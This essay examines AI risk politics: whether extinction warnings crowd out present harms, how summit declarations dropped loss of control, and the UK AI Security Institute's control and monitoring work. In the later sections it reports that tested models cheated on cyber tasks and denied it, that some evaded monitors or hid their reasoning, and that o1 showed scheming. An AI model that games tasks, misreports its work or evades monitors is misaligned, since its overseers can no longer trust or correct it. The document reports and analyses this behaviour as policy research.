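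Participants in each experiment read five headlines with short opening texts. One group read only about existential threats, another only about immediate harms, and a third only about benefits, while a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the texts would differ in topic but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

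The existential headlines did change minds about existential risk. They raised ratings of AI's capability to cause such harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. If the charge were true of public concern, the same headlines should have lowered ratings of immediate harms. Their effects on those ratings, compared with the control group, were:

| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
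|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. The adjustment accounts for the number of hypotheses tested, and researchers usually look for a value below 0.05. Six of the seven changes are increases, but only one is clearly distinguishable from chance.

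The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in the second experiment, which narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. It did not recur in the larger third experiment, so it may well have been a fluke. But that experiment had no British participants, so it cannot rule out an effect among Britons. The article's title makes a stronger claim than its results section, where Hoes and Gilardi write that they found no consistent evidence of systematic distraction.

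*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, a forum popular with the safety camp, presents the result as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes said more cautiously in a University of Zurich announcement that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

The experiments measured what people thought just after reading a few headlines. They could not measure the effect of years of coverage, and the control group had also lived through the extinction warnings of 2023. Participants could give every danger the top score, whereas a minister with room for one bill or a funder with a fixed budget has to choose. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review article, similarly treats the finding as evidence against a simple version of the charge about individuals,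 while leaving open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulation. The review also cites an opposing argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential governance agendas can create a "visibility gap" around documented harms.

Campaigners have found it hard to make the public care about extinction. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who tested messages on 1,063 respondents, argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that messages about existential risk have not produced sustained mobilisation, and that concern rises more when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. If the public pays so little attention to extinction, talk of it is unlikely to distract them much from present harms.

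### News coverage

*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) reports that language about danger and risk took up a larger share of AI coverage after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. But total coverage grew so much that almost any AI topic gained space. A present harm could therefore get a smaller share of coverage even as more people read about it, so critics of catastrophe talk could accurately cite the drop in share while its defenders cited the rise in readers.

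Existential risk was a fairly small part of coverage of AI's negative effects. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) studied 16,312 English-language articles reporting such effects, published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. About 7% covered existential risks, compared with roughly a quarter for economic risks, 13.6% for privacy, 13.0% for discrimination and less than 2% for environmental harm. An AI model sorted the articles with only moderate accuracy, so small differences between categories mean little.

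*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), a second study by the same team, covers six countries, including Britain. It reports that 38.0% of British articles on AI's negative effects covered malicious use, 36.8% covered socioeconomic and environmental harm, and 21.2% covered discrimination and toxic content. British news therefore gave considerable coverage to two of the ethics camp's main subjects. Neither study compares coverage before and after the surge of extinction warnings in 2023, so they show only that catastrophe did not dominate the news. They also count articles without weighing prominence, and a front-page warning from a famous scientist may influence ministers more than twenty stories about hiring software on inside pages.

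Research on journalism suggests another reason present harms get less scrutiny than critics want. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* describes AI coverage as generally positive and led by industry. A 2018 study of British media, well before extinction became a mainstream subject, found that nearly 60% of articles on AI were tied to companies' products, initiatives or announcements.

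### Research money

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), a philosophy paper critical of one leading argument for existential risk from AI, cites a gift of more than $600 million to the Future of Life Institute for work on that risk. Few organisations that study bias or surveillance can have received a gift that large, which helps explain why the ethics camp feels outspent. But the gift was in cryptocurrency, and nothing suggests that it would otherwise have paid for audits of hiring tools.

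Some funders of the ethics camp gave more in the same period. In August 2023, after the wave of extinction warnings, the Ford Foundation granted $1.33 million over three years to the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. Ford's 2021 grant to the group was $570,000 over five years. On 1 November 2023, the day the Bletchley summit opened, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on AI's current harms.

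These grants make an early collapse in funding implausible, but foundations plan months ahead, so a slower shift could have come later. Public funding is a better place to look for displacement because research agencies have fixed budgets. To test for it convincingly, researchers would need to track the same agencies over several years and check whether grants for safety research replaced grants for fairness research or were added to them.

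### Legislative time

Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, provide the largest count of what officials write about. They examined 684 American federal documents on AI, both proposed and enacted, from January 2020 to January 2026. An AI model recorded which risks each document mentioned and whether it set out detailed measures against them. Some of the results were:

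| Risk | Documents mentioning it | Documents with detailed measures |
|---|---|---|
| Security flaws in AI systems | 332 | 73 |
| Competitive dynamics | 251 | 41 |
| Loss of privacy | 184 | 48 |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 48 |
| Discrimination and misrepresentation | 87 | 37 |
| AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones | 38 | 10 |
| Environmental harm | 38 | 2 |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 36 | 7 |

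Discrimination appears in more than twice as many documents as AI with conflicting goals, the danger central to most extinction scenarios. Catastrophic misuse appears in modestly more documents than discrimination. The environment and the quality of work are neglected, but so is the kind of catastrophe that critics say crowds them out. Security and competition take up far more of the record. The count combines all six years, so it cannot show whether one subject replaced another. It also leaves out general laws, including those on civil rights, so it probably understates what the government does about discrimination.

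Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied six hearings on AI held by a US Senate subcommittee in 2023 and 2024. She agrees with the ethics camp that present harms were sidelined, but gives a different cause: three ideas that recurred throughout the 15 hours of testimony. These were that AI would bring enormous benefits, that nobody could stop it, and that American companies had to lead. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, thought superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away and still dismissed a pause as unrealistic. Warnings of catastrophe at these hearings did not secure even a pause, the remedy meant to address them. Leach's method was to identify common themes, so she cannot say how much each idea influenced senators.

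*Regulating AI* (2026) reports that politicians on American state committees discussed AI's benefits in far more depth than its risks. The risks they did raise were mostly present or near-term ones, such as privacy, overreliance and lost jobs.

Deepak P., a computer scientist at Queen's University Belfast, makes the most direct case for displacement in *AI Safety* (2024). He argues that the word "safety" changed what regulators were trying to protect. In the first draft of the European Union's AI Act, in April 2021, the word mostly referred to the safety of people, alongside their health and fundamental rights. By December 2023, the European Parliament was promising in a press release that AI would be "safe". He thinks this shift lets a system that discriminates pass as safe, because nobody sees the harm.

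His evidence is slight. He compares a legal draft with a press release, and the sentence he relies on in the release also promises respect for fundamental rights. The mechanism still deserves attention because it does not depend on a shortage of time. Lawmakers could spend many hours on "AI safety" and never discuss a job applicant who cannot find out why a system rejected her.

In the UK, Parliament has kept discussing present harms. The Joint Committee on Human Rights held an inquiry into AI at which Google, Microsoft, Meta and the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, gave evidence. One witness, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, made the kind of ranking that critics fear when he told the committee that it had to separate "mundane issues" such as privacy and algorithmic bias from bigger ones, including existential risk. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent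 cultural imposition*, members of the House of Lords have argued the opposite, calling apocalyptic concerns exaggerated and saying they must not distract policymakers.

Discussion has not led to an AI bill, so legislation on catastrophic risks has not displaced legislation that might have covered workers' rights. When an MP asked in May 2026 where the government's bill was, a minister answered with a point about growth, saying that the government had delivered 75% of its AI opportunities action plan, according to Westminster Brief, a website that republishes parliamentary records.

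### Why the UK institute stopped working on bias

The UK's testing institute is a harder case. Bias was among its early concerns, but when ministers renamed the institute in February 2025, they said it would not focus on bias. That December, an MP complained in a debate that the new remit moved attention from discrimination and human rights to cybercrime, "biohacking" and national security (Parallel Parliament, *AI Safety Debate*, 2025). Security policy, the change of government in July 2024 and talk of catastrophe could each explain the decision.

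The timing suggests that talk of catastrophe was not the direct reason bias was dropped from the institute's remit. Bias was included when warnings of extinction were most prominent, and was removed when ministers were mostly talking about other things. But talk of catastrophe may have contributed indirectly. The institute came out of the Bletchley summit and was built around the dangers of the most advanced models, so work on bias was always likely to be the easiest part to cut.

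Security policy is the explanation that best fits the new remit. When asked about AI safety in July 2025, the minister Feryal Clark pointed first to the National Security Strategy, as Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) records. The change of government also fits, since the new ministers had put AI at the centre of their plans for growth. In the month of the renaming, one of them promised that AI infrastructure would create "jobs and wealth in this country", according to Hansard (2025), the official record of Parliament. The two explanations are hard to separate because the same ministers held both priorities. Concerns about catastrophe and security also overlap, since an official who worries about engineered pandemics can be counted under either.

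Dated advice to ministers would help most in explaining why work on bias was dropped. If officials first proposed dropping it before the July 2024 election, the new government cannot have started the change. If the staff and money moved to research on loss of control, that would support the distraction charge, while a move to work on crime and hostile states would suggest that security policy was the reason. The election would be a weaker explanation if institutes in other countries dropped work on bias without a change of government. If they kept that work despite prominent warnings of extinction, it would be less likely that catastrophe talk was the cause.

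Ministers' own explanation is that other bodies already deal with bias. Narayan told MPs that equality and data protection law prevents AI-driven discrimination in decisions about jobs and credit. Sarah Russell, an MP and specialist equality lawyer, replied that she knew of no British cases about that kind of algorithmic bias, according to Parallel Parliament. The absence of cases could mean that the law deters employers, or that applicants cannot see the bias and so never sue. If ministers had divided up the work, the equality and data protection regulators should have received more money and staff to deal with bias around the time the institute stopped working on it.

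## Did summits and institutes drop loss of control?

Ethics critics complain that the UK's institute gave up its work on bias, while safety advocates complain that governments recognised loss of control as a danger at Bletchley and Seoul, then dropped the issue just as AI systems were becoming more capable. Most of these complaints came after the Paris summit of February 2025.

For a government, "dropping" loss of control can mean any of five things: leaving it out of a summit declaration, leaving it off the summit's agenda, removing the word "safety" from an institute's name, ending the institute's research on it, or failing to put any duty about it into law. Any of these can happen without the others. Declarations aren't binding, so changing their wording does little harm. Closing a research team does more, and outsiders may take longer to notice.

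### The wording of four declarations

Governments agreed a joint text at each of the first four summits. After the Bletchley Declaration came the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). In Paris they signed the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), and in New Delhi they endorsed the declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026). The closest that each text comes to loss of control is as follows:

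| Summit | Closest wording | What governments wanted done |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" | Urgent research; openness from developers about how they prevent such issues |
| Seoul, 2024 | "capability or propensity to evade human oversight" | More evidence; safeguards that keep people in charge |
| Paris, 2025 | None | Further work on information integrity and transparency |
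| New Delhi, 2026 | "potential security aspects" | Better understanding; voluntary measures led by industry |

The Bletchley phrase "unintended issues of control" is mild. It could describe anything from a chatbot that ignores an instruction to a system that nobody can shut down, and "unintended" excludes cases where someone sets an AI system loose on purpose. But the UK government and its guests named misuse and these issues as two sources of substantial risk from frontier AI. They mentioned control again when they encouraged developers to be open about their plans for dealing with harmful capabilities.

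In Seoul, ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the European Union were much more specific. Paragraph 1.4 of their statement said an AI system might escape oversight by evading safeguards, manipulating and deceiving people, or copying itself and adapting without explicit human approval. The ministers referred to "propensity" as well as capability, a distinction that matters for testing because a system may be able to deceive its operators without being inclined to. They called these potential "severe risks", the same term they used for models that help non-state actors obtain chemical or biological weapons. Nothing in the paragraph depends on superintelligence or human extinction. The ministers also acknowledged that they needed more data. They hoped to have proposals on thresholds for severe risk ready before the Paris summit, but this did not happen.

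In Paris the signatories commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits as "essential" to cooperation on AI safety and noted the voluntary commitments launched there. They listed safe AI among their priorities, but the only thing they called a risk was AI's effect on information integrity. They also wanted to avoid market concentration, narrow inequalities between countries and study AI's effects on jobs and energy use, all of which are closer to the ethics camp's concerns. They did not mention biological weapons, cyberattacks or AI systems evading oversight.

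The New Delhi declaration went further in the same direction. At Bletchley, governments had called "deepening our understanding of these potential risks" especially urgent. At New Delhi, they noted that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". Diplomats reuse stock phrases, so the resemblance may be accidental, but the later sentence is weaker because it refers to security aspects instead of risks and calls understanding them important rather than especially urgent. The declaration never uses the words "risk" or "safety". A generous reader could find loss of control in its references to trustworthy and robust AI, but "security in AI systems" could just as easily mean protecting a model from hackers.

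The growing number of signatories is a better explanation for the change than the involvement of governments that had never accepted the earlier language. The number rose to 57 states in Paris and 90 in New Delhi, and many of them had no advanced AI developer of their own and were more interested in getting access to the technology. France and India, which hosted those two summits, had both joined the earlier Seoul statement. China had not, but it had signed the Bletchley Declaration, including its clause on control.

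Still, loss of control was already missing from the Paris text eleven days before the summit opened, so last-minute bargaining among leaders does not explain the omission. Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, obtained a draft dated 30 January and found that the final version was identical to it.

Critics are therefore right that the declarations omit loss of control, but some of the work that the summits started still covers it. The International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at Bletchley, kept a section on loss of control in its 2026 edition, published in the same month as the New Delhi summit.

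### The protests over Paris

The Future of Life Institute had set out its hopes for the Paris summit months in advance. Bello (2024), who led the institute's work on the summit, recommended US-China dialogue on AI safety, and international "red lines" for AI development. Bello also wanted the European Union to build the voluntary commitments made in Seoul into the framework of its AI Act.

Advocates began to protest when the draft statement leaked. Andrea Miotti of ControlAI, a campaign group, objected in Transformer's *Leaked* (2025) that it omitted the global security risks of superintelligent AI. Stuart Russell called its failure to address catastrophic risks "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude", according to Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit*. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* reports that the Future of Life Institute urged countries not to sign, calling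 the text extremely vague and unambitious. Max Tegmark, the physicist who co-founded the institute, told the Deccan Herald that ambiguous pledges were "a step backwards for international and technical collaboration".

Yoshua Bengio wrote that science had shown that AI poses major risks on a time horizon that requires leaders to take them much more seriously, and that the Paris AI summit had "missed this opportunity" (Axios' *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* quotes him). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also called the summit a missed opportunity in a statement the company published.

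These critics had different concerns. Miotti was worried about superintelligence. Russell referred to "catastrophic risks", a term that usually includes engineered pandemics and other misuse. Amodei named three subjects for the next summit: keeping democracies in the lead, the risks of AI, and economic disruption. The first could well speed up the race between companies and countries that campaigners such as Miotti want to stop, and Amodei runs one of the companies in that race. His statement is good evidence that a leading developer thought the Paris summit was too complacent, but only part of it concerns loss of control.

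### The Paris programme and the New Delhi summit

Critics objected to the programme as well as the text. Anne Bouverot, who organised the summit for President Macron, dismissed existential risks as "science fiction", according to Transformer, and banners in the main hall promoted "AI Science, not Science Fiction". In *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, a commentary for the London defence think tank RUSI, Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet complained that the organisers had sidelined the International AI Safety Report. They also complained that the programme included no follow-up from the companies that had promised in Seoul to publish safety frameworks before Paris. Many of the companies had kept that promise, CSIS found, but none presented its framework at the event, and they used the stage to show new products instead.

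The speeches were mostly about opportunity. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that "the biggest risk could be missing out". OpenAI executives told Axios that government leaders in private meetings were more interested in getting data centres built than in safety. Christy Hoffman of UNI Global Union warned that AI could displace many millions of workers within five years, but she too was speaking against the prevailing mood.

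Researchers and officials could still discuss loss of control in Paris, but the subject had moved from the leaders' sessions to side events, where leaders mostly did not speak. Around 100 side events took place over about ten days, and CSIS reports that some dealt with the risks of frontier AI, "with a particular focus on loss of human control". Bengio was a constant presence at them.

Campos and Touzet suggested splitting future summits into two tracks, one on governing frontier AI and one on using AI for the public good. India instead organised its summit around seven themes: skills, social empowerment, trustworthiness, energy efficiency, science, access to AI resources, and economic growth. Loss of control could have come under trustworthiness, but the declaration's paragraphs on that theme do not mention it. Amodei had asked that the next summit not repeat the missed opportunity, but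 judging by the text, it did. Every objection safety advocates raised to the Paris statement applies more strongly to the New Delhi one, whose signatories did not even acknowledge the work done at Bletchley and Seoul.

The UK refused to sign the Paris statement. A spokesperson said it lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". Campos and Touzet thought the refusal might show that the UK was willing to defend the Bletchley legacy. A year later, however, the UK endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which is vaguer on governance and contains less about safety. If the UK had refused in Paris because of concern about loss of control, it should have refused again. The United States also declined to sign in Paris and then endorsed the New Delhi declaration, but it had reportedly objected to multilateralism and to the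 references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment.

### The case for leaving it out

Some observers welcomed what happened in Paris. *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance* (MacCarthy, 2025) takes its title from Tegmark's complaint that Paris had "guillotined" the process begun at Bletchley. Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, argues that politicians in 2023 were embarrassed to endorse fears of extinction but afraid to dismiss them. They settled on the flexible term "AI safety", which let them work on ordinary security problems while keeping the "AI doomers" happy. MacCarthy thinks the far-fetched risks always distracted from the real ones, such as amateurs making chemical or biological weapons, disinformation, and new kinds of cyberattack. He wants institutes to test for these and for bias, and he expects this testing to improve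 once governments stop worrying about runaway AI.

This is a weak defence of Paris because the signatories left out most of the risks on his own list. They included disinformation, under the heading of information integrity, but omitted weapons and cyberattacks as well as loss of control. He also oversimplifies the history when he writes that the Seoul summit emphasised AI safety "to the exclusion of almost all other AI concerns". Ministers there gave innovation and inclusivity their own sections, covering copyright, energy use and the needs of vulnerable groups.

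More seriously, MacCarthy conflates losing control of AI with human extinction. Extinction is an extreme outcome that might follow from losing control. The behaviour that ministers described in Seoul, a model getting round safeguards, is much more ordinary, and testers can check for it. In February 2025 a sceptic could fairly have replied that such behaviour had appeared only in contrived tests. The agent incidents of 2026 have made that reply much harder to defend.

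A better argument for the Paris approach is that a meeting of more than 100 countries should discuss what most of them need. In *The Paris AI Summit*, the Oxford academics Tasioulas, Cofone and Green welcomed the move away from "AI safety" rhetoric about existential threats. But they also called the summit a missed opportunity for global governance, so one can support giving existential risk less attention and still think little of what replaced it. The summit could also have been broad without being silent on loss of control, since the Seoul ministers had covered that subject in one paragraph and still had room for their other topics.

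### The UK institute's research

UK ministers gave AISI its present name within days of the Paris summit. In the announcement, they listed chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as examples of its work, but not loss of control. Someone who read only the announcement could reasonably have concluded that the institute was leaving that subject to others.

However, a House of Lords Library briefing written for a debate in January 2026 describes two AISI teams that work directly on loss of control. The control team designs and tests procedures meant to stop AI systems from undermining the people in charge of them. In one procedure, an AI monitor flags suspicious behaviour for a person to check. The alignment team funds research on making systems do what people intend, and is especially looking for methods that need little human supervision, since having people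 check everything would not scale to larger numbers of more capable systems.

The government also commissioned RAND Europe, a research organisation, to study how to prepare for loss-of-control incidents. When RAND published its findings in July 2025, twenty months after the Bletchley summit, governments and developers still had no shared definition of such an incident. RAND recommended that they agree on a clear definition and on criteria for detecting loss of control. It also recommended that developers decide in advance whom to alert and how to contain a system quickly, and that governments consider making incident reporting compulsory.

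AISI's published findings have since become more worrying. In December 2025 it reported that some of the capabilities a model would need to evade human control were improving. In May 2026, *Loss of Oversight* warned that the foundations of AI oversight were likely to erode unless somebody intervened. That July, AISI tested five frontier models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, 2026). After AISI's own agents acted against real people that summer, it paused its riskiest cyber tests. By October it had added live monitoring and resumed most of its testing (AI Security Institute, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026).

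The most important of these publications so far is *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2 December 2026), which tracked how easily a monitor can catch an AI agent doing something undesirable. A monitor is often another AI model that reads the agent's actions, its written reasoning, or both. Taylor and colleagues conclude that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated.

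The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a shorter account of the same work, reports that models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out any reasoning, which leaves a monitor less to read. They have also become better at controlling what their reasoning reveals when asked to. Recent models told to escape from weak simulated enclosures also evaded a monitor more often when it could see only their actions. AISI does not think any other method can yet fully replace visible reasoning.

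None of these findings show loss of control. The models in the escape tests were following instructions, and a system that is hard to monitor may still behave well. The findings matter because operators would rely on monitoring to discover that something had gone wrong. AISI says that "alignment is not solved" and considers oversight more important for that reason.

Ministers have confirmed that this work is within the institute's remit. Baroness Lloyd of Effra told Parliament in October 2025 that AISI studies the most serious emerging risks, including "risks from autonomous systems", according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). Two months later the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, wrote that many experts took the possibility of losing control seriously and that it "warrants close attention". Sir Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, also listed autonomous systems that might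 evade human control among potential future threats in his October 2025 speech, but said he was not forecasting "Hollywood movie scenarios".

It is harder to say how much of AISI's effort goes to loss of control. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, gives a single figure of £500 million in new money for testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences, and protection for schools, hospitals and councils. Most of that could go on cyber defence. AISI also depends on companies for access to their models, and in September 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute. But AISI clearly did not stop working on loss of control when it lost "safety" from its name.

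### The American centre

The US institute had taken part in similar work before its own change of name. In late 2024, it and its British counterpart published joint assessments of OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the companies had let them test before release. MacCarthy cites these assessments as examples of attention to real risks. Other outside testers found simple forms of scheming in o1, so a government body that examines such models before release is at least well placed to notice that kind of behaviour.

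American politics then turned against the language of safety. Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit that "the AI future will not be won by handwringing about safety", and CSIS reports widespread rumours there that the US institute would soon drop the word from its name. Four months later, it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The speech and the new name do not prove that the US dropped loss of control as a research subject. The British institute also changed its name, under a government that was likewise talking mainly about growth and security, and it continued its research on control.

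The American case depends on whether, after June 2025, the centre still tests models for deception and attempts to evade oversight, publishes the results, and has specialists for this testing. The count of federal documents by Hung and colleagues is weaker evidence, because it cannot show whether attention to AI systems with conflicting goals fell after the change of name.

### Law in the UK

The UK has never had an AI law, so it could not have dropped loss of control from one. Regulators apply existing laws to AI wherever organisations use it. Guidance issued to them in February 2024 described the ability to intervene in a system's operations, and interrupt them if necessary, as vital. That principle has no legal force of its own and is addressed to sector regulators, not to the companies that build frontier models.

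Before it won the 2024 election, the Labour Party promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The King's Speech that July repeated the commitment. In March 2025 a minister said the government was still refining its proposals, and in June the Guardian reported that the government had put off a short bill in favour of a more comprehensive one. By December the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, was telling MPs she preferred action in specific areas to "a big all-encompassing bill". The government had also said in January 2025 that it meant to put AISI on a statutory footing, but a year later it had published no legislation to do so.

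The charge of omission has the most practical force when it concerns enforcement. AISI can warn ministers that a model deceives its testers, but no British law requires the developer to fix the problem. When Baroness Lloyd was asked whether the government would give the institute binding regulatory powers, she replied that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems.

Campaigners from both camps want new laws. ControlAI, which has the support of more than 100 parliamentarians, wants to ban the development of superintelligent AI. The Ada Lovelace Institute proposes compulsory testing of general-purpose AI before release, and powers for regulators to step in when a model poses serious risks to individuals or society. The institute's proposal would cover biased models as well as uncontrollable ones, so the lack of such a law hurts the ethics camp as much as the safety camp.

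While leaders in Paris were avoiding the subject, EU officials were overseeing the drafting of a code of practice for general-purpose AI. Campos and Touzet saw "promising advances" in its early drafts on how developers should manage frontier risks.

### The subject returns in late 2026

Loss of control returned to British politics in September 2026. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, had said he believed there was a greater than 10% chance that AI could threaten human survival within ten years. MPs asked Andy Burnham, prime minister since July, about the danger. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* reports that he acknowledged "risks to national security". He was still using the language of the renamed institute, which did not quite answer a warning about extinction.

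Burnham also began to seek an international agreement on AI. On 22 September, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* that Burnham hoped to broker one in 2027, when the UK would chair the G20 group of major economies, and was presenting Britain as an honest broker. His government had not yet decided what the agreement should cover. Breese (2026) found in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that the government was struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should address.

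By the end of November, Burnham had chosen to focus on control. In a letter dated 29 November, the AI Security Institute (2026) told him it believed that, on the current course, AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though it remained "highly uncertain". It was concerned because companies increasingly use AI to build their next models. It said the prospect of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their successors without human involvement, had "come a lot closer in recent months". The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes the letter as saying there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems.

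The AI Security Institute set out the reasoning in its *Technical primer*, published the next day. AI agents already write code, run experiments and in some projects test their own ideas, although people still set the priorities and judge the results. Faster research could leave too little time to measure what models can do and build safeguards. Each generation of models would also have more influence over the next. The institute says progress could slow down as well as speed up, and it does not claim that full automation is certain.

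Burnham repeated the warning to a parliamentary committee on 30 November and called for international agreement that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". He wants the G20 to adopt a "Manchester Compact" built on four guardrails. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. The public should have confidence that AI serves good ends and stays out of the hands of bad actors. He also announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair.

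This is a stronger commitment to human control than anything in the Bletchley Declaration. The governments that signed it described control as one possible source of risk and agreed to study it, whereas Burnham treats keeping control as a condition that AI development has to meet. As part of his evidence, he told MPs that there had been more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined, and that AI had probably helped attackers disrupt the Department for Work and Pensions. People carried out those attacks, so they are evidence of malicious use rather than loss of control, and his case on control depends mainly on the institute's letter.

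The letter also shows why it mattered that AISI kept studying loss of control while summit declarations ignored it. That work allowed ministers to bring the subject back into official language within a few weeks. If the UK had closed the control and alignment teams in February 2025, Burnham would have had to rely on the AI companies to assess their own products.

Outside government, the debate has moved from whether to take the danger seriously to who should be trusted to act on it. In September, *Is AI really getting out of control?* (2026), from the London foreign policy institute Chatham House, urged governments to take a warning from Anthropic seriously, but not to let it become a pretext for entrenching American companies or escalating rivalry with Beijing. In December, the institute's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) supported using the G20 presidency to secure guardrails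 against loss of control, provided the United States and China take part.

Their past signatures are a poor guide to whether they will. Both countries signed the Bletchley text, which mentions control, and endorsed the New Delhi text, which does not. Britain is putting international agreement ahead of a domestic AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), so British developers will be under no new legal duty if the talks stall. The G20 leaders' summit is not until November 2027, and Burnham has conceded that the world cannot wait that long. AISI is due to publish its proposals for international standards before a G20 meeting in Miami this December.

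## The charge of capture by industry

Ethics critics thought the Bletchley summit gave catastrophe too much weight, while safety advocates wanted more attention to it at the Paris and New Delhi summits. Many in both camps accuse AI companies of getting governments to describe the risks in whatever way suited business. Political scientists call this regulatory capture, a concept that long predates the AI industry.

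### What counts as capture

In 1971 the economist George Stigler concluded that an industry generally acquires its own regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Dickinson (2026) quotes Stigler in *Law Proofing the Future* and explains the pattern with an argument from another economist, Mancur Olson. A badly designed rule may be very valuable to a few large firms while costing each member of the public very little, so the firms organise and the public doesn't. In Stigler's model the firms often want strict rules, because an established company can afford a licence that would keep a newcomer out.

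Later scholars also applied the idea of capture to firms that want weak rules. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) counts a policy outcome as capture if it goes against the public interest and industry brought it about by influencing policymakers through an identifiable channel. A missing law, an exemption for one firm or a regulator without money can all qualify. A bad policy that companies did not influence does not qualify, even if they profit from it, and neither does successful lobbying for a policy that serves the public.

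The process of capture "need not be a corrupt one", according to *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Officials can come to see a problem as the industry sees it without being bribed. *Regulation and NLP (RegNLP)* (2023) treats this as a cultural form of capture, and mentions executives from OpenAI and Hugging Face who offered the US Congress industry-friendly interpretations of AI risk. Cultural capture is the form most relevant to risk framing, because a summit declaration grants no licences or subsidies, and a company can directly gain only a convenient description of the problem from it.

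Some critics use "capture" more broadly still. *AI Policy for Whom?* (Ericson, Carli et al., 2025) refers to "capitalist capture" and proposes an explicitly anti-capitalist AI policy. A structural charge like this can hold even if no company lobbies, because governments that depend on private investment have their own reasons to please investors. The charge may well be true, but it is hard to test because almost any policy in a market economy would fit it.

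### What would prove it

Lobbying alone is not capture, and officials have good reasons to talk to companies. AISI could hardly test an unreleased model without its developer's help. Ministers and executives may also share a worry about AI-assisted bioweapons because they have read the same research. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) cites a warning from the political scientist Daniel Carpenter that a rule matching one group's preferences does not by itself establish capture.

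To prove the charge, a critic has to show that companies influenced a decision, that the result went against the public interest, and that the influence was the cause. Influence is the easiest of the three to document. Wei and colleagues cite figures for 2023 showing that industry hired 85% of the Washington lobbyists working on AI, and that 77% of senior European Commission officials' registered meetings on AI were with industry.

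The public interest is harder to define. The experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed named 14 goals for AI regulation, including innovation, community empowerment and preventing harm. A union official and a biosecurity researcher could disagree about whether the same summit agenda had departed from the public interest.

Causation is the hardest part of the charge to prove. The best evidence would be a dated sequence in which officials write a draft, a company objects, and the text changes in the company's favour with no other likely reason. Even then, appearances can mislead. Tran and colleagues cite a study of 854 US federal rules in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments from well-resourced groups but rejected them.

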